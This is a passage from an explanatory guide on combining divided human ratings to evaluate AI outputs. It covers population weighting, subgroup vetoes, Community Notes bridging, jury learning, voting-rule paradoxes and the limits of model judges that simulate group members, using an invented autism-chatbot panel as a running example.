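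The team then trained three classifiers. One learned from majority labels and another from the proportions of reviewers who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 reviewers and averaged those outputs. Overall accuracy was about 69%, but all three matched the majority label on at least 80% of the posts where reviewers had agreed and on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones.

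The classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 on the hateful-or-offensive cases it got wrong, compared with 0.50 for the classifier that averaged 106 outputs. Averaging tends to lower confidence anyway, but a system that flags uncertain cases for human review would still miss many of the first classifier's mistakes.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods cannot recover what majority vote discards, and that developers should change how they collect ratings, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured accuracy as agreement with the majority label. A model that reproduced every dissenter's label would have scored zero on the disputed posts. The published HateXplain dataset still contains the dissenting ratings.

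### Weighting to population shares

A population weight is a subgroup's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. A reviewer with a childhood diagnosis gets a weight of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8, and one with an adult diagnosis gets 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, so one childhood-diagnosed reviewer counts as much as seven adult-diagnosed reviewers. Counting each of the ten ratings from childhood-diagnosed reviewers seven times gives the same result. Of the 100 ratings this produces, 38 are "harmful" (14 of the 70 from childhood-diagnosed reviewers and 24 of the 30 from adult-diagnosed reviewers).

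Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of copying for training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the rest to call a tweet offensive, then trained classifiers on panels with too few of these stricter people. Copying the stricter people's ratings made the classifier's estimate of how many people would object about as good as an estimate from a balanced panel, but barely changed its yes-or-no accuracy. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying helped only on the most disputed tweets.

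Copies restore the balance but add no information. Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, a guide to software for survey weights, gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the cost. If *w* is each reviewer's weight, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the invented panel, this is 40² / (10 × 2.8² + 30 × 0.4²) = 1,600/83.2, or about 19. After weighting, the 40 reviewers are about as informative as 19 people drawn at random from the group, so the uneven recruitment has wasted about half of the reviews.

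Kish's formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as *balance* (2023) points out. In this panel they are closely related. The developer can calculate the uncertainty directly from the two subgroups:

- The variance of the weighted share is 0.7² × (0.2 × 0.8)/10 + 0.3² × (0.8 × 0.2)/30 = 0.0083.
- The standard error is the square root of that, 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points.
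- The 95% interval is 38 ± 1.96 × 9.1, or roughly 20% to 56%.

The interval includes 50%, so we can't tell from the panel whether most of the group would call the answer harmful. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ten childhood-diagnosed reviewers. If one of them changed their rating, the estimate would move by seven points, and if two more had objected, it would have been 52%. If the developer had recruited 28 people with a childhood diagnosis and 12 with an adult one, the ratings would not have needed weights, and the same percentages would have given an interval of about 26% to 50%.

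Developers can also trim large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Capping the weight of 2.8 at 2 would raise the effective sample size to about 23 but also move the estimate to 42.5%, closer to the unweighted result.

Weighting can't represent a subgroup that has no reviewers. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) notes that its weighting formulas assume at least one respondent in every subgroup. The panel that reviewed Hindi content for Pluralis was all Hindu, so no weighting could have made it represent Muslims.

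Weights also cannot correct for differences that the developer has not measured. If people who join autism forums are unusually keen on diagnosis, weighting by age at diagnosis does not remove that bias, and recruiting more of them only makes the estimate look more precise. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) measures the effect of such bias by the size of the random sample that would have had the same total error, which can be far smaller than the survey.

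### Protecting subgroups and allowing vetoes

The population-weighted verdict depends mostly on people who were diagnosed by 18, and the chatbot's advice does not concern them. A rule that protects the worst-affected subgroup prevents these early-diagnosed reviewers from outvoting people who have been in the sister's position. In this panel, the protected subgroup's objection is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adult-diagnosed reviewers alone is about 66% to 94%.

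With smaller subgroups, this rule often blocks answers by chance. Suppose that 30% of the members of every subgroup object to an answer, and that the developer divides 40 reviewers into eight subgroups of five. There is a 16% chance that at least three reviewers in a given subgroup object, and a 76% chance that this happens in at least one of the eight, even though no subgroup is worse affected than another. The developer can reduce false alarms by choosing a few subgroups before seeing the ratings and acting only when the lower end of a subgroup's interval is above 50%.

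The rule also doesn't cover what should replace a blocked answer. Suppose the developer drafts a new answer that urges every adult to seek an assessment, and 60% of childhood-diagnosed reviewers call it harmful because they expect longer queues for support. The rule would block both answers if the developer applied it to each one separately. It works better if the developer compares the answers and picks the one whose worst-affected subgroup objects least. The developer would then pick the new answer, because 60% of its worst-affected subgroup object, compared with 80% for the original.

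When a rule requires a majority in both subgroups, the result for any answer they disagree on depends on the default. The answer stays if the default is to keep it unless both subgroups call it harmful, and is removed if the default is to remove it unless both accept it. Whoever sets the default therefore decides every such case, unless the developer reports the split instead of a verdict.

A veto lets a single reviewer block an answer. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of vetoing an otherwise acceptable answer, a panel of 40 will block it 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Larger panels would block it even more often, which penalizes developers for consulting more people. Vetoes are more reasonable for narrow matters that others can check. For example, if a story names a Hindu temple priest Father Thomas, one reviewer who knows that is wrong should be able to block it, even if the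 other 39 didn't notice.

### Bridging in Community Notes

These subgroup rules need someone to define the subgroups. Bridging rules can instead infer the opposing camps from past ratings, then favour whatever both camps support. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Contributors write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

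Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at the centre of the system. It predicts contributor *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the contributor usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the contributor's and the note's positions on a line, which the software works out from who has agreed with whom. When both are on the same side of zero, the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. If only one side likes a note, this product accounts for the note's support and *i*ₙ stays low. X publishes a note when *i*ₙ passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

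A simplified version of bridging can be applied to the invented panel. "Harmful" counts as 1, and a reviewer's viewpoint, *f*, is +1 for those diagnosed as adults and −1 for those diagnosed in childhood. Ignoring individual generosity, the ratings fit 0.5 + 0.3*f* exactly, which gives 0.8 for the adult-diagnosed camp and 0.2 for the childhood-diagnosed camp. The answer's score is the part that does not depend on viewpoint, which is 0.5 however many reviewers each camp has. An answer that 70% of both camps called harmful would score 0.7. Bridging therefore gives more weight to an objection shared by both camps than to a stronger one from only one camp.

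Bridging usually doesn't settle whether a note is helpful. By January 2025, 7.9% of notes on X had qualified as helpful and 4.0% as not helpful, while the remaining 88.1% needed more ratings. X can then show the post without a note, but a chatbot still has to give the user some answer.

The method can also miss a divide. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each person and note a second position. The first axis ran from left to right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second axis, but 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a model with one axis does not show that people at one end of the second axis supported them.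 A model of autistic reviewers could similarly place people by age at diagnosis and miss a divide between those who speak and those who do not.

Bridging is also harder in small communities, because it needs many ratings from each camp. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of ratings explained the gap. A panel of 40 people who have rated a few dozen items would give the software very little data for inferring camps.

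Contributors can also fake agreement across camps. Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations how one person with several accounts could rate old notes so that the accounts appear to belong to opposing camps, then use them all to support the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. In some cases, rating a note "not helpful" raised its score. The tests covered only the core model, without X's other defences, and X has since added more. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes.

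Choosing the camps is a more basic difficulty when reviewing outputs about a group. If the camps are in-group and out-group reviewers, bridging lets outsiders block the group's complaints. If both camps are within the group, the camp that benefits from a description can block complaints about it, as the elders in the invented religious community might.

### Grounds for counting some reviewers more

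Voting rules normally satisfy anonymity, meaning the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Weighted votes break this condition. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether reviews of AI models should follow the same democratic norm, since some reviewers may have more experience or may be copying others. A developer who weights reviewers unequally needs a reason, and each of the usual reasons has a weakness.

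Weighting reviewers by population share is the easiest method to defend, because it aims to treat members of the group equally. But it gives an equal say even to members an answer doesn't affect, and a small subgroup with distinctive needs will always be outvoted.

Exposure to the harm is a reason to give more weight to the adult-diagnosed reviewers, some of whom may have put off an assessment because of similar advice, but it doesn't determine how much more. Starting from population shares, the verdict changes to "harmful" once each adult-diagnosed member counts as more than 2.33 childhood-diagnosed members. A developer would therefore keep the answer at double weight and remove it at triple weight, and the ratings cannot show which weight is right. The panel also lacks the people most exposed to the harm, autistic adults who have no diagnosis yet and whom the answer may discourage from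 seeking one.

Reviewers' knowledge is a better reason to give their ratings extra weight on factual questions than on questions of value. Reviewers diagnosed as adults know what a late diagnosis changed for them. However, all of them sought and received a diagnosis, so they may value it more than adults who decided against an assessment. Their experience is good evidence of how a diagnosis can help, but weaker evidence of whether it would help a typical 40-year-old.

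Weighting reviewers by past accuracy has a mathematical justification when a question has a right answer. If there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and reviewers judge independently, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time should then count about as much as five people who are right 60% of the time. On disputed questions, though, developers often have nothing to measure accuracy against except other reviewers' answers. The makers of POPQUORN, a dataset used in the studies of demographic prediction, removed reviewers who got low competence scores from the statistical method MACE, according to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024). This may also have removed people who honestly disagreed with the other reviewers.

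Reviewers may also change their ratings to protect their standing. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched the final outcome, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of contributors on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Long-standing contributors shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that people adapted to the rule. But Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so the rule may not explain the whole shift.

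Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting contributors by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the contributor's usual generosity and the contributor's viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way keeps full influence. The method predicted new ratings better than X's own method did. It could still give less weight to the evaluator in Fazelpour and Fleisher's example who saw a privacy risk that everyone else had missed. If she often noticed what others missed, her ratings would be hard to predict.

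Severity matters because a yes-or-no vote treats mild irritation and serious harm alike. The 14 reviewers who accept the chatbot's answer might lose little if the developer changed it, while a user who followed it could go without support for years. But people use scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can call every fault severe. A developer could allow each reviewer only a few "severe" ratings per 100 items, but a reviewer who happened to receive many terrible items would run out.

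### Jury learning

Jury learning makes the choice of weights explicit, because the developer chooses the jury. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The model learns from existing ratings, together with each reviewer's identity and demographic details. The team used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment.
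2. For a new comment, the model predicts how each individual reviewer would rate it, much as a streaming service predicts whether a viewer will like a film.
3. The developer fills the seats, usually 12, by describing who should sit in each. One seat might go to a Black woman and another to any conservative.
4. The system draws reviewers at random to fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages, so a few odd juries have little effect.

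The system also shows how many of the juries would have reached the opposite verdict and the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the decision. Developers can vary the jury with the subject, for example by seating more women when a comment is about women.

Predicting individuals rather than groups improved accuracy. The jury learning model's predictions of a person's rating were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 when it was given only the person's demographic groups and 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. The standard classifier's average error was especially high for Black reviewers, at 1.12, and jury learning reduced it to 0.65. A newer model, from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), matched or beat jury learning, most clearly on safety ratings with low agreement.

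Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly from Discord, to see what juries people would choose. Each moderator read sample comments and filled a 12-seat jury for an imaginary platform, choosing members by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the reviewers who gave the original ratings, 74% of whom were White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members.

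These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes tended to affect divisive comments. Pairs of reviewers disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decision changed, compared with 37.2% for the others.

Jury learning and the standard classifier are different models, so some of the changes may have come from the model rather than the choice of jurors. A fairer comparison would have used jury learning both times, once with the moderators' juries and once with a jury that mirrored the original reviewers. The study also did not test whether members of any real community preferred the new decisions.

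When moderators explained why some groups should have more or less say, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, six a history of marginalization, and three how they expected the group to rate. Choosing jurors for their expected ratings is close to choosing the outcome, and the system makes this easy because a developer can try different juries and see how the outcome changes.

If the invented panel has eight jurors diagnosed in childhood and four diagnosed as adults, close to their population shares, an average of 40% of jurors would call the chatbot's answer harmful. Moving three seats from the first group to the second would raise this to 55% and reverse the verdict.

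Repeated sampling can also give false confidence. Suppose the developer draws 100 juries from the panel's actual ratings, each with eight childhood-diagnosed reviewers and four others. A majority for "harmful" needs seven votes, but only two of the ten childhood-diagnosed reviewers objected, so no jury can have more than six. None of the 100 juries would find the answer harmful, even though the 95% interval for the share of the childhood-diagnosed group who would object runs up to 56%. The draws measure how much the verdict varies between juries from this panel, not how well ten people represent everyone with a childhood diagnosis. Gordon and colleagues' interface partly guards against this by rejecting groups with too few people for the resampling.

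Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions, and they recommend publishing the composition of every jury. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), Gordon said, "It really matters who you ask". Publishing the composition would let the people affected dispute the choice of who is asked.

### Strategic ratings and the limits of voting rules

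Developers often need reviewers to rank several possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Suppose the chatbot could discourage the sister from seeking an assessment, explain the advantages and disadvantages, or urge her to go, and 55% of the reviewers rank the answers in that order. The other 45% rank the balanced answer first, the one that urges her to go second, and the discouraging one last.

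| Answer | Preferred to "discourage" | Preferred to "balanced" | Preferred to "urge" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Urge | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The discouraging answer wins each of its head-to-head contests, but the balanced one has the highest average. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, the Copeland rule counts contests won, and the Borda count in effect compares averages like these. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the usual way of training a model on comparisons behaves like a Borda count under ideal conditions. If developers first reduce each comparison to its majority preference, as many do, training behaves like the Copeland rule. This data-cleaning step can therefore affect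 which answer users get.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers to which no subgroup strongly objects. That is attractive for a divided group, but it can also favour bland answers. The results also depend on which answers are compared. Without the answer that urges the sister to go, the balanced answer's average falls to 45% and the discouraging one wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, if the developer's software generated nine paraphrases of the discouraging answer, and reviewers had no preference among them, each would narrowly beat the balanced one.

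It would be natural to look for a rule without such defects. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
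- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a developer who wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to relax the condition about pairs, as the Borda count does. The theorem doesn't affect a yes-or-no verdict on one answer, where majority vote meets every condition. The problem with such a verdict is deciding whose votes to count.

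A related theorem shows that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 55% could pretend to like the balanced answer least. Its average would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and the discouraging answer, their real favourite, would win.

Reviewers can manipulate numerical ratings too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a reviewer who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 pulls it down to 4, closer to what the reviewer wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the reviewer gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median can fail to reflect the ratings of a large minority. If 21 of 40 reviewers rate an answer's harm at 2 and the other 19 rate it at 10, the median is 2.

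Even when reviewers are honest, the rule for combining their votes can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest of the three majorities, picks B. A developer who chose the rule after seeing those votes could pick any winner and still describe it as the voters' choice, so developers need to choose the rule, and preferably publish it, before the reviewers start.

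## Using models to stand in for group reviewers

Every rule for combining ratings needs people to supply the ratings, but people can read only a small part of what a chatbot writes. At one minute per rating, five ratings for each of a million outputs would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore use a second model, called a model judge, to rate outputs as the group would. Examples include Community Scorers and the simulated panels of jury learning. A model judge can learn from members' past ratings, apply a checklist based on what members say, or follow an instruction to answer as a member.

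### Predicting the ratings of the people a post targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, wanted to find posts that members of the targeted group would rate differently from most reviewers. Their system works in three steps:

1. One model reads a post and names the group it may harm. Software then converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to a standard name.
2. A second model reads the post together with a description of a reviewer and predicts that person's rating, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The description covers demographics and experience online, such as whether toxic comments have ever targeted the person.
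3. The system picks out the reviewers who belong to the named group and reports their predicted ratings.

The team trained the second model on the social media comments used for jury learning. Its average error in predicting individual reviewers' ratings was 0.69 points, 22% lower than the 0.88 points for a model that saw only the text. The error was also 33% lower for predicting how much reviewers' ratings of a comment varied, and 22% lower for predicting the average rating among members of the targeted group (0.59 compared with 0.76). However, each comment had only five reviewers, so the targeted group's average was often the rating of one or two people.

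The first step, naming the groups, was less reliable, and if the system names the wrong group, it predicts the wrong people's ratings. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it got the groups exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

Race was the most useful demographic detail, but adding only race left the error at 0.88, no better than using the text alone. Adding race along with the reviewer's social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem reduced the error to 0.79, as much as the full set of demographic details did. This fits the earlier evidence that group membership alone predicts little about an individual.

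Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the system to help collect more diverse ratings, not to replace them. It can flag posts that the targeted group probably sees differently, so a developer knows which to show to members. The models behind it are now very old, but later tests by Orlikowski and colleagues also favoured learning from people's real ratings. The drawback is that a model can't learn this way until the group has supplied some ratings.

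### A checklist based on workshops with members

If few ratings exist, a developer can ask members what matters to them and give a model their answers as a rubric (a list of criteria to check). *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* describes a trial with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Researchers from each community chose two objects important to it, such as the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.

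In hour-long online workshops, participants judged 10 or 16 pictures of each object and listed what a good picture needs. The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture passes only if it meets all of them. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not be a wooden walking stick.

The participants supplied information that the model lacked. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubric for the braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, although notetakers with ordinary keyboards are common too. That preference is about how participants want others to see them, so even a model with complete information about notetakers would need their input.

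But the rubrics leave out whatever participants disagreed about. Some accepted a cane with red reflective tape and others did not, so the researchers dropped the tape from the rubric. When the researchers applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority judgement on over 80% of the pictures. This is a weak test, because the same judgements had shaped the rubrics. Participants also disagreed on 33% of the pictures, which a single verdict per picture cannot show.

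The team then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new pictures. It agreed with the researcher who had run the workshops on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. Most of the pictures were bad, however, so a judge that rejected everything would have done at least as well for five of the six objects:

| Object | Pictures the researcher accepted | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
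|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o accepted about ten of the 50 notetaker pictures, but the researcher had rejected roughly three-quarters of the ones it accepted. A developer who used GPT-4o to choose pictures for publication would have published mostly bad ones.

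GPT-4o was good at checking colour, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white. It was poor at checking shape and material, agreeing only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters and 46% of the time on the material of a drum's head. Many of the criteria it got wrong were very important to participants. A newer model may recognize shapes better, but it would still apply a rubric that omits the disagreement about red tape. No new members rated the 300 pictures, so the study measures how well GPT-4o imitates a researcher's use of the rubric.

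### Telling a model to answer as a member

In the cheapest method, the evaluator adds a line to the prompt telling the model to answer as, for example, a blind person. This requires no ratings or workshops.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect models to be poor stand-ins for group members. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and when a text mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted. A model that learns from such text may imitate what sighted people think a blind person would say, which the researchers call misportrayal. Training also rewards models for predicting the most likely words, which favours a group's typical answer over its full range of answers. The researchers call this effect flattening.

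The researchers tested both predictions with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. In mid-2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models the same questions, collecting 100 answers for each identity. They checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to the imitations. Four of their measures compared the wording or meaning of the answers, and two compared positions on a five-point scale.

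Four models answered a question about what life in America is like for a person with a given identity. Scoring each model on six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

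Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal when models labeled text, for example as toxic or not, because naming an identity made little difference to their answers. This is only mildly reassuring for a review, since if naming an identity hardly changes a model's ratings, it does not add the group's view to them.

Flattening appeared on every question. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five positions on the scale. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, it began to produce nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's. If a developer told such a model to answer as an autistic person and asked it 100 times whether autistic people want a cure, even 100 identical answers would not be evidence that autistic people agree.

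A developer who needs only one rating per item may care less about variety in the ratings. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023) had nine models rate the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails from the POPQUORN dataset. When the prompt didn't mention an identity, the models' ratings were closer to White reviewers' ratings than to Black or Asian reviewers' ratings. Asking how a Black person would rate the text improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black reviewers' offensiveness ratings, but not GPT-4's. It made both models' predictions of Black reviewers' politeness ratings worse.

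Newer models have not removed the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) reports tests of 23 open-weight models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still rate differently. For one comment, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, while four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both sets average 2.5, but the men's ratings would have to move by an average of one point to match the women's. The researchers used this distance to calculate a similarity score from 0 to 1.

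Telling a chat model (one trained to follow instructions) to answer as a Black person made its offensiveness ratings less similar to Black reviewers' ratings, lowering similarity by 0.074 on average. The models exaggerated a real difference: on a scale from 0 to 1, Black reviewers rated comments 0.052 higher than reviewers in general, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The models also produced differences that the reviewers' ratings barely showed. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039.

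The harm was mostly confined to offensiveness ratings. On politeness, the instruction did not make the models' ratings less similar to those of any minority group. The instruction also helped every group when the researchers used versions of the models without instruction training. Sun and colleagues used the same two POPQUORN tasks, so the studies are not independent. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models might do better, although larger models in this study did not respond to the instruction any better than smaller ones.

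A model can still predict a group's average opinion better than a single member of the group can. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this is common, partly because models' estimates vary less than people's. In the earlier example, 60% of a group find a sentence insulting. Treating one member's yes or no as an estimate of that share gives an expected squared error of 0.24. A model that estimates 40% has a squared error of 0.04, even though it gets the majority verdict wrong. Averaging the answers of six randomly chosen members would match the model's accuracy, and a larger panel would beat it. Asking the model again would probably produce the same error.

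### Testing a stand-in against real reviewers

Agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, proposed a check based on whether a model fits into a panel about as well as another person would:

1. Collect at least three human ratings for each of about 100 items.
2. Draw items at random, allowing repeats, and pick three human ratings for each.
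3. Replace one of the three with the model's rating, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if at least 95% of the draws keep the loss of agreement within a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

If the human reviewers' alpha is 0.40, for example, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so alpha with the model on the panel has to stay above 0.34.

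The researchers ran the test on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on ratings of how persuasive a text was, so a model that passes on one task may fail on another.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. A model that rates at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1, because there is so little agreement for it to reduce. In the study of reclaimed slurs, 11 of the 18 alphas were below 0.2, so the test would be of little use for most of those questions.

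Even where people agree more, a judge can pass while ignoring a minority. The researchers simulated ten reviewers in two camps, varying the split from 9–1 to 5–5. A judge that followed the larger camp often passed. When the larger camp dominated, a judge that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if it made fewer mistakes than the human reviewers, because its ratings disagreed with most of theirs. For example, if most of a panel's autistic reviewers were diagnosed in childhood, a judge that perfectly reproduced the views of those diagnosed as adults could fail, while one that ignored those views could pass.

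The remedy is to run the test separately within each subgroup. Omar and colleagues did this with the DICES conversations and 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models passed with the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6 narrowly failed among Latinx reviewers. The passes are also less reassuring because the reviewers' own alpha was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups.

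The standard test doesn't penalize flattening, because a judge that makes a panel more uniform raises the agreement score. The researchers offer a stricter version that rejects such judges, but it needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, a judge exactly as accurate as the human reviewers passed the stricter version only 52% of the time.

Every version of the test requires ratings from real people. Testing a subgroup requires at least three ratings per item from its members, so a test with 100 items needs at least 300 ratings per subgroup. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the reviewers.

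### Model judges on questions that divide people

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots that give balanced answers on disputed subjects are also balanced judges. It tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions without a settled answer. The questions came from ten datasets and covered moral dilemmas, politics, social customs and matters of taste. One question was whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends.

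Each model first answered the questions directly, with the option of calling them debatable. Then, as a judge, it compared short arguments for the two sides and either chose one or declared a tie. On controversial questions, the share of neutral results was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models judged than when they answered. When the models instead scored each argument separately on a scale of 0 to 10, the gap fell to between 46 and 68 points.

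Part of this gap may come from the change of task. A judge can prefer the better-written argument without favouring its conclusion, and the researchers found that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. But for some questions the researchers knew how people's answers were divided, and the judges that most consistently took sides matched those answers least well.

A model acting as a judge might compare one chatbot answer saying that autistic people disagree about a cure with another saying that nobody should want a cure. The model could prefer the second answer even if it would write the first itself. A chatbot trained on such preferences could learn to take a side that its developer never chose.

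### Sorting items for people to review

Model judges are easier to justify when they help choose what people review. A system like the one Fleisig and colleagues built can send members the items on which they probably disagree with most reviewers or with one another. A model judging against a rubric can pick out pictures with an obvious fault, such as a cane of the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues also accept simulated members in pilot studies and where the material would distress real members, provided that the developer weighs the harms of misportraying the group and flattening the differences within it.

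The evidence does not support treating a model judge's verdict as the group's approval, using one to settle disputes among members, or using simulated members to measure how divided a group is. A stand-in that has passed a test within each subgroup is safer, but only for the kind of item tested.

When a model judge selects outputs for group members to review, they should also read a random sample of the outputs it did not flag. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 outputs about deaf people and flags 2,000. If deaf reviewers see only those 2,000, they can correct false alarms, but they cannot find the faulty outputs that the judge missed. If they also read a random sample of 300 from the other 98,000 and find no faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 98,000 are faulty. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 980 faulty outputs that no deaf person has read.

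## Judging a model's output when the group is divided

To call an output faulty, someone has to know what a good one looks like. This is easy when a picture shows a cane in the wrong colour, but harder with the chatbot's answer about a cure for autism. Of the two dissenters on the invented panel, one wanted the answer to show more respect for people who would welcome a cure, and the other wanted it not to discuss a cure at all. The developer therefore needs a standard for a good answer that doesn't require everyone to approve of it.

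### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three such standards. An *Overton* pluralistic answer presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. All three can apply inside a single group:

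| Target | What the model should do | Example: a cure for autism |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Cover the views that members reasonably hold | Explain why most autistic people do not want a cure and why some do |
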